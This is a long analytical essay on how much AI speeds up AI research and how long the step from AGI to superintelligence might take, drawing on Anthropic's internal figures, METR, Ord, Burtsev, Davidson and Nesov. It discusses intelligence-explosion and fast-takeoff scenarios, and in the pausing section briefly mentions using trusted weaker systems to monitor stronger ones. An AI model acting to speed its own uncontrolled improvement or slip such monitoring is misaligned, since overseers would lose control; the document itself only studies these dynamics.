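Anthropic has published more about AI's role in its own research than most developers, and its figures range widely. In September 2026 it introduced an R&D Automation Index, which grades work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records.

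| Measure at Anthropic | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output with AI | Median of about 4 times in March 2026 | Anthropic |
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity with the best internal model | Average of about 12 times in October 2026 | The Indian Express |
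| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Mint |
| Pace of capability gains, against the earlier pace | About 2 times in October 2026 | METR |

Only the last row measures progress. The 80% and the 26% are shares of work, and we can't tell from them how much longer people would have needed to do that work. People might have done some of it almost as quickly themselves and left some of it undone. For example, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so they shouldn't be counted as four years saved on the path to the next model.

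Anthropic also says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 people, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the twelvefold estimate comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence. People answered without much thought, and even correct answers about their own work would not show how much the whole company had sped up.

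A similar gap appears outside the AI laboratories. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads showed no corresponding rise. Some of the extra code may lead to products later, but so far most of it has not led to software that people use.

### From faster coding to faster research

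Even if every line of the extra code were useful, research would speed up much less than coding. Suppose researchers spend 40 of every 100 hours writing code, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The coding now takes 4 hours. The other 60 hours, which go on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting them, stay the same. The work takes 64 hours instead of 100, so research goes about 1.6 times faster:

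1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1.56

Even if coding took no time, research would be only 1.67 times as fast. If coding were ten times faster, researchers would have to finish the other 60 hours of work in 46 to double the pace of research, so AI must help with more than code.

Faster coding can also add to the other work. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and that staff now have many more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. If extra reviewing raised the 60 hours to 70, the speed-up in the example would fall from 1.56 to 1.35. But the example assumes that researchers keep doing the same kinds of work, an assumption Kokotajlo and Lifland dispute in their reply to Amdahl's law.

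The limited supply of computing power for experiments reduces the effect further. In Davidson and Houlden's growth equation, researchers who think four times as fast make software progress only twice as fast if their computing power stays the same. If software accounts for half of all progress, the overall pace rises by a factor of 1.5. The same calculation turns the twelvefold estimate into about 2.2, close to METR's figure of 2. The agreement may be a coincidence, given how weak the polls are, but the calculation shows that a very large gain for individual researchers is compatible with a modest gain for the field.

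### Separating AI from everything else

METR's assessment also includes the most direct estimate of how much of the acceleration AI caused. Bot Mutiny reports a guess of perhaps 80%, which METR calls substantially uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to it in late 2025, with AI's share growing over time.

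This guess implies a rough speed-up multiplier of about 1.7. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because AI already gave researchers some help in the earlier period and the calculation counts only the help added since. It could also be lower. According to Infobae, METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement.

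Other researchers can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

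Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research is hard even for people with all the data, because so much changes at once. A new model might be better because the company trained it on more data, hired better researchers or found a new training method. AI may have helped with each of these, but nobody can see how long the same work would have taken without it. The randomised experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggest would avoid this problem, because teams with more labour and teams with less would work in the same months with the same methods.

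Until someone publishes such an experiment, outsiders rely largely on laboratories' measurements of themselves, and small choices of wording can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. The public version said AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. A system card the following month gave an estimate of at least 1.5.

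All these estimates are above 1, so it seems very likely that Anthropic now reaches each new level of capability sooner than it would without AI. The size of the effect is less certain, and any multiplier from about 1.2 to 2.5 would easily fit the evidence.

It is harder to establish whether AI has made each interval shorter than the one before. Intervals shortened around 2024, but AI did too little of the research then to have been the main cause. They may have shortened again at Anthropic since October 2025, and if so, AI was probably the main cause. That would be only one example of the pattern, at one company over one year.

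### Why the record stops near human level

These results come from a period when people could still do most of the tasks themselves. A task that no person can do has no length on METR's scale. Many benchmarks also require someone to know the right answer, or at least how to check it. We can't tell from these measures how much harder the next improvement becomes once AI is better than the people who set the tests.

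The measured gains are also concentrated in work with clear criteria for success. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the starting result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

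Without such rules, AI does much worse. According to Newsroom America, one of the new tests in METR's November update required models to design evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff judged the designs and found none of them useful. Redwood Research likewise thinks that AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its ability to do tasks, except in areas where developers have trained it heavily.

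Anthropic has some evidence that models are getting better at choosing the next step in research. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen badly, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Selecting moments when the researcher had chosen badly favoured the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

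Judgement of this kind matters more than coding speed for the later steps in a stepwise forecast. For every multiplier of 25 or more, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI chooses experiments at least as well as the best people do. A multiplier of about 2, from assistants that people still direct, is weak evidence of how fast research would go under those conditions, and even weaker evidence of how much work the later steps would take, because nobody has completed one.

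## Delays that do not shrink

In the formula T = D/m, a large enough multiplier makes any interval as short as we like. Real development can't speed up so evenly, because each improvement must pass through several stages before it helps produce the next. Researchers find a better method, test it in experiments, train a new system with it, check that system and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

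Training takes up much of the time between one AI system and the next. In early 2025 a leading system took about three months to train, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs had been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI also notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the model's announcement. That wait need not delay the next system, because a company can use a model internally before announcing it.

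Ord points out that AI improves through many loops of very different lengths. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, would take decades.

### Three months added to every step

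Write F for the part of a step that takes the same calendar time however good AI becomes. The interval is then

T(k) = D(k) / m(k) + F

Kokotajlo and Lifland do not include such a term in their forecast. They account for waiting by lowering the multipliers instead. As an illustration, the table adds a delay term to their numbers, on the assumption that each step needs exactly one new generation of AI and that each generation stops research towards the milestone for three months.

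| Step | Research only | With three months added | Share of the interval spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 0.40 years | 0.65 years | 38% |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 0.30 years | 0.55 years | 45% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 0.16 years | 0.41 years | 61% |
| Total | 0.86 years | 1.61 years | 47% |

The total nearly doubles, though ASI still arrives less than two years after the superhuman coder. Each interval is still shorter than the one before, since adding the same amount to each can't change their order, but they shrink proportionally less. The last interval was about half as long as the second and is now three quarters as long.

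The delay matters most where research is fastest. Over the last step, research averages about 594 times the human-only pace, but the delay reduces the overall speedup to about 230 times. Even infinitely fast research could not raise that above 380, because the step would take humans 95 years and the delay alone takes three months.

The assumption of one generation per step may matter more than the length of the delay. If the step to ASI needed two generations, it would take 0.66 years, longer than the step before it. But a single training run could produce a system that passes two milestones at once. The three-month delay may also be too long, because researchers can keep looking for better methods while the next system trains.

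### Why generations of fixed length rule out infinite growth

In Solomonoff's model, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into four years only because the intervals approach zero. If we add three months to each interval, the first ten doublings take about 6.5 years, and every later one takes at least three months.

Ord's paper generalises this. Most growth models assume AI improves continuously, so that each small gain immediately helps produce the next. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, with time measured in generations. In the continuous model, capability becomes infinite after exactly one generation. Its graph has a vertical asymptote at that point, and Ord calls this singular growth.

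Suppose the gains arrive only at the end of each generation. Capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. Each generation multiplies it by a larger factor than the last, so growth is faster than exponential. But capability is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of generations have passed and each adds a finite amount. This remains true with stronger feedback, although capability grows faster.

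*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a similar result for an equation close to the growth models above. In this equation, new ideas immediately make further ideas harder to find, but they help the AI workforce only after a fixed deployment delay. Any delay above zero prevents a singularity, whatever the value of r. When r is above 1, the exponent of capability is eventually multiplied by r in each delay period. With r = 2 and a six-month delay, a capability level of 10^3 would become roughly 10^6 after six months and 10^12 after a year. The proof does not cover systems that also have any instantaneous feedback.

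Singular growth remains possible if the generations themselves get shorter. Ord's theorem gives two conditions, and growth is singular exactly when both hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
2. The gains in capability add up to infinity. This is the boundlessness condition.

Generation times that approach zero don't guarantee infinitely many generations in a finite time. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the first ten generations take about 2.9 years, the first thousand about 7.5 and the first million about 14.4, and the total grows without limit. If the nth generation takes 1/2^n years instead, the times are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into one year. Capability then becomes infinite within the year even if each generation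 adds only 1 to it.

A loop that fails one condition has no singularity, however easily it meets the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops. In the first, the generation time falls as 1/n and each generation multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the second, the generation time falls very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second loop has a singularity, despite its much smaller gains.

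The example also shows that whether a loop has a singularity may be a poor guide to the next few years. If both loops start at 1 and the first generation takes a year, the one without a singularity passes 10^600 in just over two years, while the one with a singularity takes about a century and adds less than 3 to its capability in the first ten generations. So ruling out singular growth doesn't rule out extremely fast growth. Ord says that even a steady tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into each year, could be dangerous.

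### Doubling time and generation time

Forecasters usually report AI's doubling time on some measure. Ord warns against confusing this with the generation time, which is how long one loop of improvement takes. The doubling time is the generation time divided by the number of doublings per generation, so a one-second loop that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-second loop that quadruples it.

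Suppose every generation takes six months in the example that went from 1 to 3.3 million. The doubling time is 6 months in the first generation, then about 3.8, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.6 months in the next four. It approaches zero even though each generation still takes six months.

If a stepwise model sets a milestone at every doubling, a fixed generation time guarantees a minimum wait between systems but not between milestones. The average interval between milestones would shrink towards zero, but they would arrive in bunches. The fifth generation alone contains almost eleven doublings, and all of them would arrive on the day the new system was ready.

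Ord doubts that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If each generation improves capability by the same proportion, he expects an intelligence explosion to have several phases. While humans do the research, growth is exponential and capability doubles at constant intervals. As AI shortens generation times, growth becomes faster than exponential and the intervals shrink. Once generation times can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, and the intervals are constant again. Growth then slows and the intervals lengthen as capability nears a ceiling. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would show how much shorter they could still get.

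### Feedback, difficulty and delay in Burtsev's model

Burtsev puts the delay into an explicit model of the path to AGI and ASI. His reproduction number, R, compares the feedback that AI research actually gets with the rate at which progress becomes harder:

R = (χ × a) / σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose a small improvement in AI would make research 6% more productive, half of that gain survives, and the next improvement is 2% harder to make. R is then 1.5. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

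Progress can be fast even if R is not above 1. If a company doubles its research effort, everything happens twice as fast, including the rise in difficulty, and R stays the same. Without feedback, Burtsev's step to AGI takes 24 years and the step from AGI to ASI takes 72. Doubling the effort would cut them to 12 and 36 years, but the second would still take three times as long as the first.

When R is above 1, the delay limits how quickly the effects of an improvement can grow. However much effort goes into research, their growth rate can't exceed

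ln(R) / delay

With R = 2 and a delay of six months, the effects can at most double every six months. To double that maximum growth rate, developers would have to halve the delay or raise R from 2 to 4. More researchers or chips would help only if they shortened the delay or raised R.

The 24 and 72 years come from the shape of the difficulty curve. Burtsev's scale puts AGI at 0.5, ASI at 0.8 and the limit at 1. Without feedback, the pace of research is proportional to the square of the distance left to the limit. The second interval is therefore shorter than the first only if the average multiplier between AGI and ASI is more than three times the average before AGI. The table lists those multipliers, calculated from his scenarios, all of which have a six-month delay.

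| Feedback strength, a | Average multiplier before AGI | Average multiplier from AGI to ASI | Second interval divided by first | R on reaching AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 27 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 160 | 0.1 | 3.7 |

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths because they produce different kinds of behaviour. He also has no direct evidence for how steeply research gets harder or how fast χ rises, so none of these rows is a forecast.

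In the row with a = 3, the second interval is slightly shorter than the first, 11.8 years against 12.9, although R has been below 1 since well before AGI. The effects of new improvements are fading by then, but the help that AI already gives to research remains. Capability rises more slowly after AGI, by 0.3 in 11.8 years compared with 0.5 in 12.9, so the interval shrinks only because ASI is closer to AGI on the scale than AGI is to the start.

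The last row shows again that the interval can be shorter than the delay. ASI follows AGI after 0.45 years, but an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, so the systems that speed up the final step are all weaker than AGI.

Burtsev treats chips, power and buildings as a separate limit, because they may restrict what a company can run even if its research goes well. He supposes that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that supply grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year, or about 28% compounded annually. If supply at the time of AGI is eight times what AGI needs, the limit has no effect on the 11.8-year interval. If it is only twice as much, supply has to grow another 50-fold, which takes about 16 years however fast the software research goes. These inputs are invented too, and a better algorithm could reduce the 100-fold requirement. But if ASI needs far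 more hardware than AGI, the interval could depend on how fast that hardware can be built, powered and housed.

### Shortening the training run

Developers choose how long to train, and faster research would give them a reason to train for less time, so part of the delay can shrink. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are a poor choice, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. A simple formula gives a similar figure. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips provide 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, the best length for a run is 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about one month.

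Developers would have to use some of their progress to shorten training. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a more capable system in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's rough median estimate is that, once AI has automated AI research, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer but still happens. In an aggressive case where one doubling would have been enough, two are needed, so retraining slows the fastest scenarios most.

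This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought also tried a simple simulation in which automation comes suddenly, while runs are still long. Software research starts at about ten times the pace of early 2025, and half of the computing power goes to continuous retraining. The table gives the time until capability becomes infinite in the simulation, though in reality some other limit would take over first.

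| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 100 days | First training run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the intelligence explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Forethought concludes that the explosion would probably last more than ten months if training runs still took 100 days when it began, but that a shorter explosion is much more plausible if runs already took only a month by then.

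Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their larger simulation and found almost no difference. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one is 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For ten years of progress, it is 19% with retraining and 17% without. Retraining doesn't lower these chances, partly because it also makes slowdowns milder. When progress slows, developers can go back to longer training runs, which yield more capability. But in this variant, training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles, with no minimum, so the result doesn't show how a minimum training time would affect these chances.

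Several delays might not shrink as AI improves. More chips shorten a training run only if they can work on it in parallel, and Forethought warns that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if they can't. Some experiments have to run for weeks before they show anything. Safety testing also takes time, but Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand a new system or check that it is safe.

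Developers can make some improvements without retraining a model, such as better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways to run it. These take effect almost at once, and Forethought thinks large gains of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff. Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. His view seems more likely to hold for the whole path to ASI, but a few months of quick gains could still carry AI past one milestone.

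The effect of a minimum delay depends on its length. In the AI 2027 example, a minimum of one month per step brings the total to about 1.1 years, and the intervals still shrink steeply. A minimum of one year per step, which might be realistic if each generation needed new data centres, brings the total to almost 3.9 years. The intervals would then be nearly equal, at 1.40, 1.30 and 1.16 years, even though the average research multiplier still rises from 10 to 594.

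## Whether reaching AGI earlier makes the next interval longer

Companies keep installing chips whether or not anyone has built AGI, so an AGI that arrives early has less hardware to work with than it would have had a few years later. The step from AGI to ASI may then take longer, but ASI can still arrive sooner because the work starts sooner.

Suppose the step from AGI to ASI needs 20 years of work at the pace AGI would make possible in January 2028, and this pace doubles every two years purely because companies add chips.

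| | Early AGI | Late AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | January 2028 | January 2036 |
| Pace of research at that point | 1× | 16× |
| Interval | 6 years | 1 year |
| ASI arrives | January 2034 | January 2037 |

Reaching AGI earlier brings ASI forward by three years but makes the interval between them six times as long. Two forecasters who agree on every date in the table could still disagree about which case is "faster" if one means the date of ASI and the other means the time from AGI to ASI.

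If nothing else changes, an early AGI shouldn't delay ASI, because the people who have it can still do everything they would have done without it. But whatever makes AGI arrive early can also affect how long ASI takes to follow. In Burtsev's comparison of ways to organise research, the rival blocs reached AGI nine months before the open ecosystem but reached ASI about ten months after it.

AGI might also come early because AI turned out to be easy to improve, which could mean less work remains. In the example, research goes 16 times faster in 2036 than in 2028, so the interval after an early AGI is shorter only if that AGI leaves less than a sixteenth as much work as a late one.

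### Reasons for a short interval after an early AGI

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy has the most detailed model in which early AGI and fast takeoff occur together. He starts by estimating how much computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and his median is 10^36 operations. He then guesses that AGI needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Takeoff lasts as long as developers take to cross this gap.

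Lower training requirements make AGI arrive sooner and also tend to shrink the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the amount needed for AGI. If AGI needed only 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, and today's AI can't yet automate 20% of tasks, the gap would have to be less than 1,000-fold. In Davidson's simulations, ruling out impossibly large gaps shortens the median takeoff from about 5 years to about 4.

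Developers would also cross the gap faster if AGI is easy to build. They can scale up quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run, and that share would still be small when they start crossing the gap. In a simple version of the model without AI help, effective compute grows about fivefold a year until the share can't rise further, then about 2.5-fold a year. A 10,000-fold gap takes about 8 years to cross, while a 100-fold gap, crossed entirely at the faster rate, would take less than 3.

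Davidson, using his median of 10^36 operations, gave about a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 50% chance that it would last less than three years. With a median of 10^31, the chances rose to 40% and 70%.

This all concerns the period before AGI, because his takeoff ends when AI can automate 100% of cognitive tasks. He separately and much more roughly estimated that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year. His main reason was that AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. He did not work out how this later interval would change with the date of AGI. The argument about unused chips may apply to this later interval, but the argument about the size of the gap does not, since the training requirement for AGI does not limit how much harder superintelligence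 is to reach.

Some of Davidson's inputs are also out of date. According to AI Futures Project, his model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected. With newer data, the model's median is in the late 2020s or early 2030s. AGI would arrive earlier because developers progressed faster, not because it needed less computation than he assumed. If they did so partly by using a larger share of the world's chips, they can't increase that share as much again, so the earlier date doesn't necessarily imply a faster takeoff.

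Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives two other reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AGI comes late. First, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, both AGI and whatever follows it will take longer. Second, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, chip designs or chip production, and developers will probably automate the fastest of these feedback loops first. An intelligence explosion that needed only better software would probably happen early, so a late one is more likely to depend on building chips, which is slower.

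The AI Futures Model shows the same pattern. In 17% of its simulations, AI feedback is at least as strong as in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, where each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The share rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. This difference comes partly from the developers' assumption that research taste tends to improve quickly in runs where coding does.

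The pattern can reverse if we hold the difficulty of AGI fixed. *Gradual take off implies shorter timelines* argues that, for any given difficulty, AGI comes earlier if takeoff is gradual, because useful AI then exists well before AGI and can help to build it. Someone unsure about the difficulty may still expect an early AGI to go with a fast takeoff, because a low threshold for explosive growth would make AGI both early and sudden.

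### What an early AGI may lack

Kokotajlo doubts the pattern in his own model. He suspects that takeoff would be extremely fast if AGI came late, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. He also expects the first methods that reach the relevant thresholds to use computing power inefficiently, leaving much room for quick gains.

A rough estimate from Davidson and Houlden's growth equation, using their median values, is that an AGI with a tenth of the chips does research at about a quarter of the pace. This doesn't depend on how easily labour can replace computing power, because AI researchers also run on chips, so an early AGI has less of both.

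An early milestone may also leave more skills to learn before the next one. Kokotajlo and Lifland place the superhuman coder between an AI as good as a company's median researcher and a superhuman AI researcher. In their median case, humans would need 5 years of work to get from the first of these to the last. If the coder arrives after 1 year of that work, 4 years remain, but if it arrives after 3 years, with better research taste, only 2 remain. They call the two parts "anti-correlated" because a longer first part leaves less work for the second.

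At the extreme, the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, and the interval is zero. In all these cases, apart from any help the coder gives along the way, an earlier coder makes the interval longer without bringing the superhuman researcher any sooner. The same could be true of AGI. A company that claims AGI once its system matches people at most tasks, while the system still lacks some skills that research requires, will reach AGI earlier by its own definition and then wait longer for ASI.

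### An AGI that thinks fast but learns slowly

The missing skill could be the ability to learn. Vladimir Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026) describes how this could make the interval very long. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Nesov expects AI to manage a limited form of this between 2028 and 2032, by writing training tasks for whatever it can't yet do and training a new model on them. He counts the result as AGI because it could eventually learn anything.

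Such an AI would reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people, but each round of learning would require a new model and take weeks or months. Nesov thinks this would prevent a rapid takeoff because inventions build on earlier ones. Using what it already understands, the AI might make a larger single advance than any human researcher, but it couldn't make many in a row without learning from each one. It would therefore have no great advantage over humanity in finding the method it lacks, a way to keep learning deep skills as it works without damaging the ones it already has.

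More chips would make each round of training faster. But Nesov expects growth in the chip supply to slow just as AGI arrives, because transistors barely shrink any more and the machines that print advanced chips are limited in number. He estimates that the largest model of 2031 will train on chips that draw 10 gigawatts, so a thousandfold increase would take 10 terawatts. In an earlier post, *Slowdown After 2028*, he similarly argued that without a transformative commercial success by about 2029, there would not be enough funding for spending to keep rising at the current pace, and repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050.

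In the newer post, robots eventually end the wait.

| Stage | Nesov's dates |
|---|---|
| AI automates the building of new models and becomes AGI | 2028–2032 |
| AGI makes robots useful for most work | 2030–2034 |
| Robot-run industry can build as much computing power as human industry | 2034–2039 |
| It can build 1,000 times as much | 2044–2050 |

The last row assumes that robot-run industry doubles every year, which makes it about a thousand times larger after ten years. Training cycles would then be a thousand times faster, and the slow learners could discover in months what would otherwise take them centuries.

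Nesov presents this as an upper bound, since someone could find the missing method at any time. He gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, at most about four years after AGI on his dates, so his median interval is far shorter than the twenty years in the title.

His argument also supports the claim that an earlier AGI means a longer wait less than it seems to. In his scenario, AGI starts the growth of robot industry, so delaying AGI by ten years would also delay most of the extra chips by ten years. A later AGI would shorten the wait mainly by giving human researchers ten more years to find the missing method. If they found it before AGI arrived, there would be no long wait.

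Several commenters on the post think Nesov overestimates how hard the missing method will be to find. One expects people and AI to make quick progress on it. Nesov replies that the problem is already very old and could easily go unsolved for another 15 years. He adds that in some sense it took more than 60 years to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another commenter objects that transformers would have been useless on earlier computers. This seems right, so the 60 years are a poor guide to how long a problem takes to solve once the hardware is ready. But if new methods have to wait for hardware, slower progress in chips would also slow the search for them.

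A commenter raises another objection by quoting the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI can learn to find training methods that need less compute, because the results are easy to check, and can even learn to predict which improvements will still work at larger scale. Nesov answers that better research taste doesn't help much if the AI can absorb its findings only by training another model. But a method that cut the compute needed for training tenfold could shorten each cycle as much as ten times more chips would. Nesov doesn't address that possibility in his reply, and it seems to be the most serious problem for his argument.

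On hardware, one commenter expects chipmakers to expand and competing designs to fill any gap. Nesov answers that newer chips need more time on the same scarce printing machines. Others think investors will pay for mass production of robots before AGI makes the robots profitable, which could bring the later dates forward by a few years.

Kokotajlo, writing before Nesov's post, also took slow learning seriously as a limit on current AI, but he was not sure that AI must overcome this limit before it can greatly accelerate research. A company could collect experience from all its deployed agents, update its models regularly and quickly build new training tasks. He expected new methods to follow soon after research sped up. He and Nesov therefore disagree about whether AI that learns slowly can still invent much faster than people. If it can, the interval could be short even with 2028 hardware.

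### Pausing before AGI and after it

Most of these models assume that developers go as fast as they technically can. Davidson's estimate of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence assumes that nobody decides to slow down, and Nesov's upper bound assumes no ban or pause. A deliberate delay can change the interval even if ASI is no easier or harder to build, and the effect depends on when the delay happens.

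The table adds a two-year pause in AI research to the early case above. For simplicity, we assume that a pause before AGI delays AGI by the full two years.

| | AGI | ASI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | January 2028 | January 2034 | 6 years |
| Pause before AGI, chip supply keeps growing | January 2030 | April 2034 | 4.3 years |
| Pause after AGI, chip supply keeps growing | January 2028 | April 2034 | 6.3 years |
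| Pause before AGI, chip supply also stops growing | January 2030 | January 2036 | 6 years |
| Pause after AGI, chip supply also stops growing | January 2028 | January 2036 | 8 years |

If companies keep adding chips, a two-year pause delays ASI by only about four months, because research resumes at twice the pace. ASI arrives on the same date whether the pause comes before or after AGI, but a pause before AGI shortens the interval from AGI to ASI, and a pause after AGI lengthens it. To delay ASI by the full two years, the pause also has to stop the growth in chips. The four-month estimate depends on research speeding up steadily with the supply of chips. If something else limited the pace, such as experiments that take a fixed time, a pause would delay ASI by more.

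In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, investing more before takeoff makes takeoff significantly faster if investment hasn't reached its maximum when takeoff begins. If investment would have reached its maximum by then anyway, reaching it earlier doesn't change the top speed. A pause before AGI therefore seems most likely to cause a faster takeoff later if spending is still rising when the pause begins and the pause doesn't stop that rise.

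The two years would also be useful for different things. During a pause after AGI, people could study the system they are worried about and use it for safety research. Forethought considers a long period with human-level AI under human control a major advantage of slow takeoffs, partly because developers could use trusted weaker systems to monitor stronger ones. But that period has its own dangers, such as engineered pandemics and war between great powers, and Forethought notes that delaying ASI prolongs exposure to them.

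A pause by one company may have a much smaller effect than the table indicates. If the leader stops for two years and a rival is six months behind, AGI arrives only about six months later than it otherwise would. The rival would then decide whether to pause after AGI.

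## Estimates of the time from AGI to superintelligence

Published estimates of the time from AGI to superintelligence allow for anywhere from less than a week to more than fifty years. The range is this wide partly because forecasters disagree about how AI research works. They also measure between different milestones, and some of the best-known figures aren't lengths of time.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives an estimate at the short end in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks today's language models will never become superintelligent, but that once someone finds the right kind of AI, reaching superintelligence could take between no time and two years. The forecasting site Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, has the widest range. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), users predict how long the first superintelligent AI will take to follow,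 and their median at the end of October 2025 was 32.8 months.

The table uses each source's own milestones. Converting an interval that starts with an automated coder into one that starts with AGI would require an estimate of the time between those two milestones.

| Source | Date | From | To | Estimate | Can computing power grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | Yes |
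| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | ASI | Median of about 1 year | No |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | Full automation of AI research | One year later | 57% chance of at least 3 years' worth of progress | No |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Full automation of AI research | One year later | Median of about 5 years' worth of progress | Yes, 3.5-fold |
| Byrnes | 2025 | A new kind of AI first looks relevant to AGI | ASI | 0 to 2 years | Yes, but little is needed |
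| Metaculus | October 2025 | Weak AGI | First superintelligent AI | Median of 32.8 months | Yes |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | December 2025 | Automated coder | ASI | 26% within 1 year, 43% within 3 | Yes |
| Lifland's own view | December 2025 | Automated coder | ASI | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 | Yes |
| Nesov | 2026 | AGI | Rapid takeoff | Median of at most about 4 years, upper bound of about 20 | Yes |
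| Genewein and colleagues | 2026 | Median human ability | Better than large groups of experts | Left open | Yes |

### Where the clock starts and stops

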